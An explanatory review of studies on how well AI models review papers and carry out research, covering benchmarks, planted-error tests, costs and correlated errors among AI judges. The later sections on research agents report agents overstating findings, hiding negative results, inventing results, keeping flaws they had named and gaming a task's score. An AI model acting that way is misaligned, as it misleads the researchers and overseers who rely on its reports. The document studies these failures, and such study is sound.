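Kim and colleagues' PeerReview Bench, a test built from 78 of the papers, is a step towards measuring omissions. It takes the human criticisms that met all three standards and counts how many of them an AI reviewer also raises. With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.7 did best of twelve models, at 39.0 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 26.6 percent with the same limit and 42.3 percent when it could make up to fifteen.

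The human reviewers also mostly missed each other's points, so these rates don't show that an AI reviewer overlooks more than a person does. The benchmark also uses an AI judge to rate the AI reviewers' criticisms, and the judge seems generous. It rated 88.9 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as meeting the standards, far above the scientists' 60.0 percent.

*PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) used a wider list of flaws, pooled from human and AI reviews of 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from Google, discarded the invalid flaws and sorted the rest into critical ones, such as a faulty proof, and minor ones, such as typos. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the reviewers found.

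| Reviewer | Critical flaws | Minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 31.1 | 25.3 |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4 | 47.0 |
| DeepReview | 34.9 | 23.1 |
| TreeReview | 24.5 | 31.6 |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| SEA | 19.7 | 20.8 |

The complaint about surface feedback fits TreeReview best. It found a larger share of the minor flaws than of the critical ones and spent about a quarter of its effort on presentation. Humans and three of the AI systems found a larger share of the critical flaws.

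All five systems are older, and those with a stated model size ran on small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the table is a poor guide to what leading models can do. But it shows that the reviewing procedure matters. TreeReview and Reviewer2 both ran on 14-billion-parameter models from the Qwen family, yet Reviewer2, which writes questions about a paper and then answers them, found far more critical flaws.

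Reviewer2's lead may be partly an artefact of the scoring, because a reviewer's own valid criticisms are added to the pool. A system that raises many valid points gets credit for each one, and the pool leaves out any flaw that every reviewer missed. The sorting by severity is also uncertain, because senior researchers who checked a sample from 25 papers had only fair agreement with Gemini.

Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues also found that human reviewers caught a larger share of the critical flaws in papers that the conferences rejected than in papers they accepted, while none of the AI systems showed a significant difference. They call this the strongest evidence that AI reviewers lack human judgement. But the conferences based their decisions largely on human reviews, so the flaws that people noticed were partly why those papers were rejected, whereas the AI reviews did not influence the decisions.

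### Buggy code and misread results

In *PRISM*, an AI judge decided which flaws were real. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) used a human standard for comparison, though the humans were mostly students. It covered 72 data-analysis projects from a graduate course at the University of Michigan. Each project fitted a model of a hidden process, such as the spread of a disease, to data that reveal it only partly. About five students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked their points, added others and combined them into one review.

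Four versions of an AI reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the same reports and code. One had no special instructions, and the others had checklists or extra steps. On average, each found about a third of the problems that the human reviewers had found, with no significant difference between the versions.

The AI reviewers also found errors that the humans had missed, especially in the code. In one epidemic model, the program treated the number of people currently infected as the number of *new* infections. All four versions caught this, while the human review raised only a suspicion of a problem with how the model handled noise.

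Another team wanted to know whether adding immigration improved its model of a disease. The code changed the settings but lacked the command to rebuild the model, so both runs almost certainly used the version without immigration, which made the comparison meaningless. Only the AI reviewer without special instructions found the error. Lee and colleagues think the checklists directed the other versions of the reviewer toward different problems, as the 471-word prompt may have done in the Zubeldia audit.

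The human reviews contained 271 problems that all four AI versions missed:

| Type of problem | Number missed by all AI versions |
|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 |
| Interpretation of results | 77 |
| Presentation and figures | 60 |
| How to improve the model | 40 |
| Subject knowledge and context | 15 |

One of the misinterpretations concerned a parameter that could take many values without making the model fit the data any worse. The students who wrote the report suggested that their search for the best fit had failed. A human reviewer pointed out that the search could have worked perfectly, because a change in one parameter can cancel out a change in another. In that case, the data can't determine the parameter. The AI reviewers often checked whether such a result was calculated correctly, but they were worse at noticing when a conclusion didn't follow from it.

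A student reviewing another project investigated a strange spike in Covid cases in Georgia and found a news report that about 12,000 of the cases came from a single facility catching up on old results. The AI reviewers had no internet access, so their failure to find this is not evidence about their ability.

More than a fifth of the problems that only humans raised were surface problems with presentation, such as missing captions and reversed axes. In these projects, it was the AI reviewers that had read the code closely.

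### Reviews for 22,977 conference papers

The largest trial of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write a clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers. The reviews together took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. They gave no scores and supplemented the usual human reviews.

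Authors and committee members rated their agreement with statements about human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to +2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. Their worst result was for overemphasising minor issues, which put them 0.38 points behind human reviews. They were also somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

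Among the reviewers and more senior committee members who responded, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. The most frequent complaint in the written comments was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Consistent with this, the system found 76 percent of the planted errors that affected correctness but 45 percent of those that affected significance.

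The survey supports the claim about fundamental flaws fairly directly, but it only records opinions. Only about 2,000 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews, and people chose whether to answer. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because an AI review never recommended rejecting their paper. Only 13.8 percent of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. That figure would probably be higher if the AI reviews had often exposed fatal flaws that everyone else had missed, unless committee members weren't taking them seriously.

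At another AI conference, ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviews written by people rather than on the papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive private feedback from a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The feedback pointed out vague comments, apparent misreadings of the paper and rude remarks. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had followed most of the advice.

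The ICLR trial is good evidence that AI feedback can make a human review clearer. It provides almost no evidence about whether AI can find flaws in papers, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to suggest new criticisms. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had about the same chance of acceptance as papers with none.

James Zou, a Stanford researcher who worked on the ICLR trial, had earlier helped study feedback from GPT-4. Of the 308 researchers in that study, 57.4 percent found GPT-4's comments on their own papers helpful, and 82.4 percent thought them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. According to Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues, GPT-4 covered about as many of the relevant points as humans did but had systematic gaps in methodological depth. Zou and his co-authors on the ICLR trial see great potential in AI feedback that makes reviews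 more specific, but they left every decision about a paper to the human reviewer. They suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, might handle more complex issues.

### Surface feedback and fundamental flaws in newer models

The claim about surface feedback was fair for some earlier systems, and it still describes the small model that Thorne and colleagues tested on grant proposals. It is mostly wrong about GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro when they can read a paper's files and code. The impression may last because the newer reviewers still pad their serious points with trivial ones, and an author who reads a page of minor complaints before learning of a faulty proof may well remember the minor complaints.

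The claim that AI reviewers miss fundamental flaws is harder to judge. The student projects and the AAAI survey support it for problems of interpretation and significance, at least for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Newer models may have improved, since Claude Opus 5 was far better than Opus 4.6 at choosing the sounder of two experimental designs in *Tampered ML*. But none of the studies of full reviews had an independent list of each paper's global flaws, so it is unknown what share AI reviewers miss, or whether humans miss fewer.

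## What a stronger reviewer adds over a cheaper one

AI reviews in one 2026 test cost anywhere from less than a cent to about $50 a paper. Stronger models tend to find more local errors as well as more global flaws, so buyers can't assume that a cheap model is enough for local errors. Some flaws get past cheap and expensive models alike.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models of different sizes to criticise summaries, and the larger ones wrote more helpful criticisms. On most tasks, the larger models were also better at criticising their own work, even though their mistakes were harder to spot. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code, caught more of them than people paid to do the same job, but it also made up bugs. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and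 made up fewer.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models how an overseer's skill at a task depends on its general ability. In this model, skill rises with ability only over a middle range. Below that range the overseer can't do the task, and above it more ability doesn't help. If that is right, a stronger reviewer is worth paying for mainly when a flaw, local or global, is moderately hard to find.

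### A hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. General-purpose models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made the test harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. He removed a statistical transformation that meta-analyses (studies combining the results of earlier ones) require from one paper, and the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome from another.

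Litvak then gave the papers to a range of models and to two paid reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model judged which comments matched the planted errors. Litvak spot-checked its decisions but did not check all 100 errors by hand.

| System | Planted errors found | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
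| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

GPT-5.5 found about twice as many errors as Gemini 3 Flash and cost 75 times as much. Reviewing all ten papers cost $3.00 instead of $0.04, so each of the 35 extra errors cost about 8.5 cents to find. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.4 without reasoning costs about 5 cents per extra error, and moving from there to GPT-5.5 costs about 15 cents, which is still trivial if the error would have spoiled a study.

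Newer and more expensive models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer errors than Sonnet 4.6, which is older and cost less than half as much, and GPT-5.4 found slightly fewer with high reasoning than without. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors. Opus 4.8 also made only 227 comments to Sonnet's 356, which may explain part of the pattern, since Opus may have noticed just as much and reported less of it.

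Most of the cost probably comes from checking the comments. GPT-5.5 made 312 more comments than Gemini 3 Flash, about nine for each extra planted error it found. If an author needs five minutes to check a comment and her time is worth $30 an hour, checking the extra comments would cost $780, or about $22 per extra error, which makes the 8.5 cents negligible.

Litvak did not count false positives, so nobody knows what she would get for that money. The original papers had faults of their own, so many of the additional comments may be correct and useful. If most are wrong, she might be better off with the cheaper review.

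### Noticing what is missing

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan before running it) and its assurance that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

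*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) suggests why omissions might be a special problem for language models. The researchers gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The scores combined the share of missing lines the models found with the share of their answers that were right.

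The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 percent, and no model scored above 40 percent on the code. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored at least 86 percent. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by an average of 35.7 percent. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to pick out relevant parts of its input, because missing text leaves nothing to pick out.

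These models were old by 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. A model that can run code can also easily avoid this limitation by using an ordinary file-comparison program, which lists every missing line.

The program wouldn't have helped with Litvak's papers, since the reviewers never saw the originals. A reviewer has to expect a paper to mention unreported measures to notice that it doesn't. A list can create that expectation, and may have done so when GPT-5 found most of the missing disclosures in *PaperAudit-Bench*. A cheap model with a list of the disclosures expected in psychology might have caught the omission that all of Litvak's systems missed, though he didn't test this.

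### The most local errors were the hardest

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, ranging from genomics to pure mathematics. "Surface" errors changed a sign, subscript or number in an equation. The other errors were false claims, broken reasoning in proofs, and mistakes in the design or interpretation of experiments, such as reversing cause and effect.

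Local errors were not the easiest to find, since surface errors had the lowest detection rate. When asked to review a whole paper in one pass, GPT-5.5 found 46 percent of the surface errors, compared with 67 percent of the false claims and 67 percent of the experimental errors. With better instructions, it found over 80 percent of the false claims and experimental errors but only 47 percent of the surface errors.

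A paper can contain hundreds of symbols that might be wrong, and an altered subscript is harder to notice than a strange claim about cause and effect. A few of the surface errors were also faulty. One of the researchers checked a sample of 40 planted errors of all kinds and found that 33 were clearly valid, while some altered numbers had become nonsense.

The "better instructions" come from OpenAIReview, a free program that works with any model. It takes the model through a paper one passage at a time and gives it the neighbouring passages, a running summary of the paper, and a fixed list of things to check. The table shows the percentage of errors that each model found in 24 papers.

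| Model | One pass, simple request | With OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0 | 55.8 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4 | 45.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7 | 33.0 |

The first two models are leading ones and the other four are cheaper. DeepSeek with OpenAIReview came close to GPT-5.5 with a simple request. So a careful procedure can make up for much of the difference between a cheap model and a strong one, but the strong one still does better when both use it. In another part of the study, the procedure also raised DeepSeek's output from about 4 comments a paper to about 13, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how many of the comments were false.

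Some tests suggest that a stronger model's advantage extends across different kinds of error. Stronger models did better on every type of flaw in *Tampered ML*, and Zubeldia and colleagues found much the same ranking of systems for subtle, clear and blatant errors. Nguyen and colleagues break down the cheaper models' results by type of error, but the counts in that table don't add up to its total, so it can't settle whether a stronger model helps more with some types than with others.

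A cheap model may be enough for an overall verdict. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of real conference papers, one strong and one weak by measures such as citations and reviewers' scores, and checked whether the weak paper received more comments. With OpenAIReview, the weak paper received more comments in 83 percent of pairs when the model was GPT-5.5 and 80 percent when it was the cheap Grok-4.1-Fast, but only about 60 percent with the other three cheap models. The pairs came from the extremes of quality, so they were easier to tell apart than most. Medical reviewers were also better at rejecting a bad paper than at listing its errors.

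Human reviewers of these conference papers wrote 39 percent of all the comments but 80 percent of those about a paper's novelty or overall approach. However, Nguyen and colleagues excluded from their analysis the section of overall feedback that opened the AI reviews, where such points naturally belong. The figures therefore don't show that AI reviewers, cheap or expensive, are unable to judge a paper as a whole.

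### When a weak checker does as well as a strong one

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Each checker saw the problem and a proposed solution, but not the right answer, and had to accept or reject the solution.

As the problems got harder, checkers rejected more correct solutions. They often tried to solve the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected a correct solution when their own was wrong.

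How many wrong solutions the reviewers caught depended more on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B, a mid-sized model, rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematical solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Their solutions resemble a plan with a false framing assumption, in which each later step looks fine.

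The difference greatly affects how far a user can trust the solutions the checker accepts. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the checker accepts 90 percent of those. If it rejects 68 percent of the wrong ones, about 74 percent of the solutions it accepts will be correct. If it rejects only 17 percent of the wrong ones, about 52 percent will be correct, hardly better than the 50 percent it would get by accepting everything.

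Zhou and colleagues used this kind of improvement to compare a strong checker, GPT-4o, with a weaker one, the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The two were nearly equal in three situations. On easy problems, both recognised correct solutions, and little was left to improve. On the hardest problems, neither helped much. When a strong model had written the solutions, both missed most of its mistakes. In all three situations, checking raised the share of correct solutions by about ten percentage points at most.

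If a cheap reviewer and an expensive one do equally well, both may be good enough, or neither may be. A buyer can't tell which by comparing their reviews, so she needs to test them on work whose flaws she already knows.

On problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy as a checker rose steadily with its ability to solve the problems itself. This roughly matches the curve that Engels and colleagues proposed, which is flat at both ends. GPT-4o was far behind the leading models by 2026, so problems that were too hard for it may now be in the middle range, where paying for a better model helps most. The problems also had definite answers, unlike the charity's plan.

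### Four reasons for missing a flaw

A reviewer can miss a flaw because she doesn't reason well enough, doesn't know the subject, can't access the evidence, or isn't looking for that kind of flaw. A stronger model helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

| Reason for the miss | Example in the tutoring plan | What a stronger model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | She reads both dates but doesn't connect them | A lot |
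| Subject knowledge | She doesn't know that pupils who choose extra lessons may differ from the rest | A lot if the knowledge is widely published, little if it is local |
| Access to sources or tools | Nobody has shown her the attendance registers | Almost nothing |
| Not being asked | She checks the sums because the request mentions sums | Something, since strong models check more unprompted |

In the second column of results for OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 found 71.6 percent of the errors and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite found 33.0 percent. All six models read the same papers with the same instructions, so most of that gap must come from the first two reasons, reasoning and knowledge. These results don't show how much each contributes, because models that reason better also tend to know more.

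Comparing the two columns shows that OpenAIReview raised the two leading models' scores by 12 and 14 points and DeepSeek's by 25, so a strong model seems to need less guidance. But part of the gain comes from reading the text in smaller pieces and would exist even if the request hadn't changed.

When a document is missing, greater ability can at most help a reviewer realise that she needs it. A very good reviewer of the tutoring plan might ask to see the attendance registers even with no particular reason to suspect them. But a cheap model given the registers and asked to compare them with the plan would probably find the absent pupils more reliably than the best model without the registers.

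The original rule therefore sorts flaws by whether they are local or global, when a buyer needs to know why her current reviewer misses them. GPT-5.5 missed half of the altered subscripts, which were purely local errors. The infeasible dependency in the tutoring plan is global, but a cheap model should catch it if given both dates and a suitable question.

### Several reviewers, few independent votes

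The charity could use several cheaper reviewers instead of one expensive one. It could then *pool* their reviews, keeping every flaw that any of them reports, or have them *vote*, keeping only those that most of them report.

In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, 20 more than GPT-5.5 alone. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain came from using different models. All nine general-purpose entries in his table together cost about $1.91 a paper. Adding the two paid services raised the total to 93 errors, but Refine.ink alone cost about $500 for the ten papers, or $50 each.

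Different models still miss many of the same things. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the six models with OpenAIReview together found 83.3 percent of the errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 99 percent, because the share missed by all six would be the product of their separate miss rates.

Pooling reviews also pools their false positives. Litvak's 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates. Somebody has to go through them, and letting the reviewers vote on which ones to keep is a tempting shortcut.

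A majority vote among reviewers discards any flaw that only one of them noticed, and catching those flaws is the reason to pool reviewers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows a similar loss on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. When several models were wrong, they usually picked the same wrong answer.

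According to a formula from survey statistics, a group of *n* similar judges provides about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. This correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges like them could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one.

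Better models still make many of the same errors as each other, and may share more of them than weaker models do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

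It is unclear whether it helps to use models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference between leading models from the same company and from different ones. Mixing strong judges with weak ones made the group more independent. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the group from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three strongest models, because the added judges were independent partly by being wrong more often.

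All of these judges chose between fixed answers, so the figures don't apply directly to written reviews. But reviewers of a plan can also share errors because they usually read the same file. If the charity sends its plan to ten models and leaves out the attendance registers, all ten may approve it, and their agreement will be almost no evidence that the pupils are in school.

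## Research projects carried out by AI agents

An AI agent that carries out a whole project has to choose the data, measures and methods itself, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished plan or paper. A poor early choice can spoil all the later work. Researchers often have these agents review their own work, so the projects also show what happens to a flaw after the agent finds it.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

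Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing credits. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

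The first question was whether people can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers. The method had to use a distinctive property of that kind of model.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the only technical problem people had to fix was a bug in the software running the agents. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

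The authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa gave the paper on traits a 2, and Viet Nguyen gave the paper on the alarm a 1. Their main objections were of three kinds:

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Local errors | Terms drift, and one measure appears without explanation | The main text and an appendix describe different tests |
| Design flaws | The agent picked five traits by hand, and the results did not extend to ten. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then scored them by counting words typical of that trait. | The agent tested mostly on artificial changes to the data. It took a few failed signals as proof that no signal would work. |
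| Poor choices of direction | The method had no clear advantage over an existing one, and the paper showed no practical use for it | The recommended alarm repeated earlier work and used nothing special about TabPFN |

Nguyen wrote that tests on more real datasets would not change his score unless the paper also had a new method. Resolving the two conflicting descriptions could change his score, so at least one local error also mattered to him.

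He also agreed with the agent's individual findings, because he had seen the same signals fail in his own work. The mistake was to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work, which rests on the unstated assumption that the agent had tried every promising signal. Any reader of the paper could doubt this assumption, but a reviewer would have to find a signal that works to prove the conclusion false.

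### How the flaws survived review

The agent working on the alarm discarded all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, after small tests, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then set out to argue that no such alarm could exist. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one.

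Each agent could send its paper to a second agent, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised several of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. One was Nguyen's main objection, that six failed statistics did not rule out an advantage from looking inside the model. The reviewer also asked how a fixed list of words could measure whether a text was verbose.

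Both agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither dropped its approach and started again. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the reviews listed the most damaging objections alongside many minor ones, and that the agents gave them all similar weight. Human authors complain about such padding in AI reviews, and it seems to mislead agents too.

The agents handled some local errors better. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught all five errors before the final draft.

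It's unclear how good the reviewing agent was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The task may have encouraged the negative result about the alarm, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed.

Detailed case studies like these can show how a global flaw arises and that an agent can learn of it and still keep it, but not how often this happens. Even if agents produced an acceptable paper half the time, two rejections in a row would happen a quarter of the time. Africa and Nguyen also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each already had his own answer to the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which they disclose as a possible bias.

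Kirgis and colleagues also gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. This agent found and used a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and its work contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left when it began to test one at scale. The failures are therefore less likely to be specific to one model or agent program.

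### Eight hundred shorter projects

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) tried to measure how common such failures are, using 100 tasks built from published research in seven fields. In 70 of the tasks, the agent received the scientific background and an open question, but not the original paper's answer. In the other 30, it was given a score to improve. The time limit was four hours.

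Eight systems, each using a different model, attempted every task. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.7-Max, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. An AI judge based on Claude Opus 5 then reviewed each project's logs, code, data and report. It sorted the failures into 45 types, which Fei and colleagues group into four classes.

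| Class of failure | Share of all failures (%) | Common types, with the percentage of projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that don't match the code, data or literature | 31.0 | Conclusion doesn't follow from the method (77.5); code differs from the described method (72.1); experiment doesn't test the hypothesis (52.5) |
| Shallow thinking and failure to change course | 27.6 | Agent finds a severe flaw in its own review and leaves it (82.5); review misses a fatal flaw (62.8) |
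| Shortcuts and overclaiming | 33.5 | Overstated findings or hidden negative results (78.1); circular tests (69.0); a measure that doesn't fit the aim (68.1) |
| Engineering | 7.9 | Faulty or unstable code (25.8); broken or missing files (25.1) |

Engineering problems, which include infeasible plans, were again a small part of the trouble. Infeasible plans affected 9.9 percent of projects. One agent trained a system to help a robot grasp objects, but used ordinary processors. To finish in time, it shrank the images from 4056 by 3040 pixels to 64 by 64 and cut the training from 139 rounds to 12. The system never succeeded, and the agent concluded that the hypothesis was false, although the original method had succeeded in 82 to 91 percent of attempts.

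These percentages are probably too high. The judge was asked to find 25 to 40 problems per project, and a program normally sent back any analysis with too few, including any with fewer than three problems in the agent's self-review. The judge may have reported some of the roughly 16 failures per project because it had to find enough problems. In a check of 50 projects, human experts agreed with about 85 percent of the failures it reported, but they used the same rubric.

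The quotas would also make the eight systems look more alike than they are. Fei and colleagues argue that current models in general cannot check their own work and change course. Part of their evidence is that the same failures recur in every system. But the total ranges from 1,396 failures for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1,818 for Qwen3.7-Max, and some types of failure vary much more. For example, the judge found invented results in 3 of the 100 projects by Opus 4.8 and 36 of those by Qwen3.7-Max.

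The figure for measures that don't fit the aim may also count some reasonable choices as flaws. In the example that Fei and colleagues give, an agent studied how small British firms adopt digital technology, and the judge faulted it for not calculating the prediction error that the original paper had reported. But the agent had seen only the background and the open question. The human checkers often said that the flaws planted in *Tampered ML* were reasonable alternatives, too.

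### Flaws that agents found, missed or praised

Most often in the study, agents failed by finding a severe flaw and leaving it in place. One agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network, and reported that the simple model did 22.4 percent better. The network explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the data, so it was hardly better than predicting the average every time. When the agent reviewed its work, it wrote that the network was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It still opened the abstract with the 22.4 percent figure, although Fei and colleagues say it could have fixed the comparison with one line of code.

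The prompt may partly explain such cases. It required agents to finish with a sceptical review naming the weakest point in their argument, and to hedge any conclusion that rested on weak evidence. It didn't require them to repair the work, so an agent could easily follow the instructions and leave a flaw it had named unfixed. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the Kirgis study had days and money left for repairs and still didn't rethink their projects.

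Another agent, running on MiniMax-M3, made an error in a power analysis, a calculation of how likely a study is to detect a real effect. The study had a two-by-three design, and the agent's formula wrongly multiplied by an extra 2 × 3 = 6, so it reported a power of 23 percent, when the usual formula gives roughly 8 to 14 percent. In its review, the agent called this analysis the paper's "strongest contribution" and said the weakest point was an interpretation that it had already hedged.

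Fei and colleagues call the error fatal. It is also local, since a statistician could demonstrate it by checking one line of code. I think "fatal" may overstate the damage, because the agent was already presenting the statistical power as too low, and the correct figure is even lower. But the review clearly failed, since it certified a calculation it should have checked.

Some agents did competent work on the wrong thing. One task was to learn the solutions of certain equations from data. The task description happened to state the exact solution of one equation, so the agent submitted that without reading the data. Its error was close to zero, but it hadn't learned the solution from data as the task required.

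Another agent's score was the average of its results on six problems. The agent correctly noted in its log which problem was lowering the average, one with a score of −12.1. After one failed attempt to improve that score, it switched to a problem it was already doing well on and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This increased the average by 0.07, whereas raising the worst score to zero would have increased it by about 2.

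Fei and colleagues suggest that software could refuse an agent's report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. That would probably have stopped the building forecast from going out with its original abstract. It would have helped less with the two papers that Africa and Nguyen rejected, because those agents did keep weakening their claims but needed a better idea. Fei and colleagues accept that software can't help when an agent never considers a second hypothesis, because nothing is written down to compare with the first.

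### Where people still step in

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that works on deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

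According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months. More than half had needed at least one human intervention. This figure counts restarting a crashed program the same as telling the agent that it's answering the wrong question. It also leaves out failed tasks, where poor choices of direction may be more common. Much of the agents' work was coding, running evaluations and fixing infrastructure, and only a small part was high-level planning, so people probably still made most of the choices that could produce a global flaw.

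Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, supplied no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress and not stop. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents checked results with formal proofs or computation where they could. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked so far, a much better record than that of the two rejected papers. Newer models may be one reason. Another may be that a proof assistant such as Lean can check theoretical results, while nobody can check a choice of personality traits in the same way. But they estimate that a full review would take them months, and they don't claim that all of the work is correct or new. Nguyen had also accepted the agent's individual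 findings about TabPFN, but still gave the paper the lowest possible score.

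## Wrong research direction in automated alignment research

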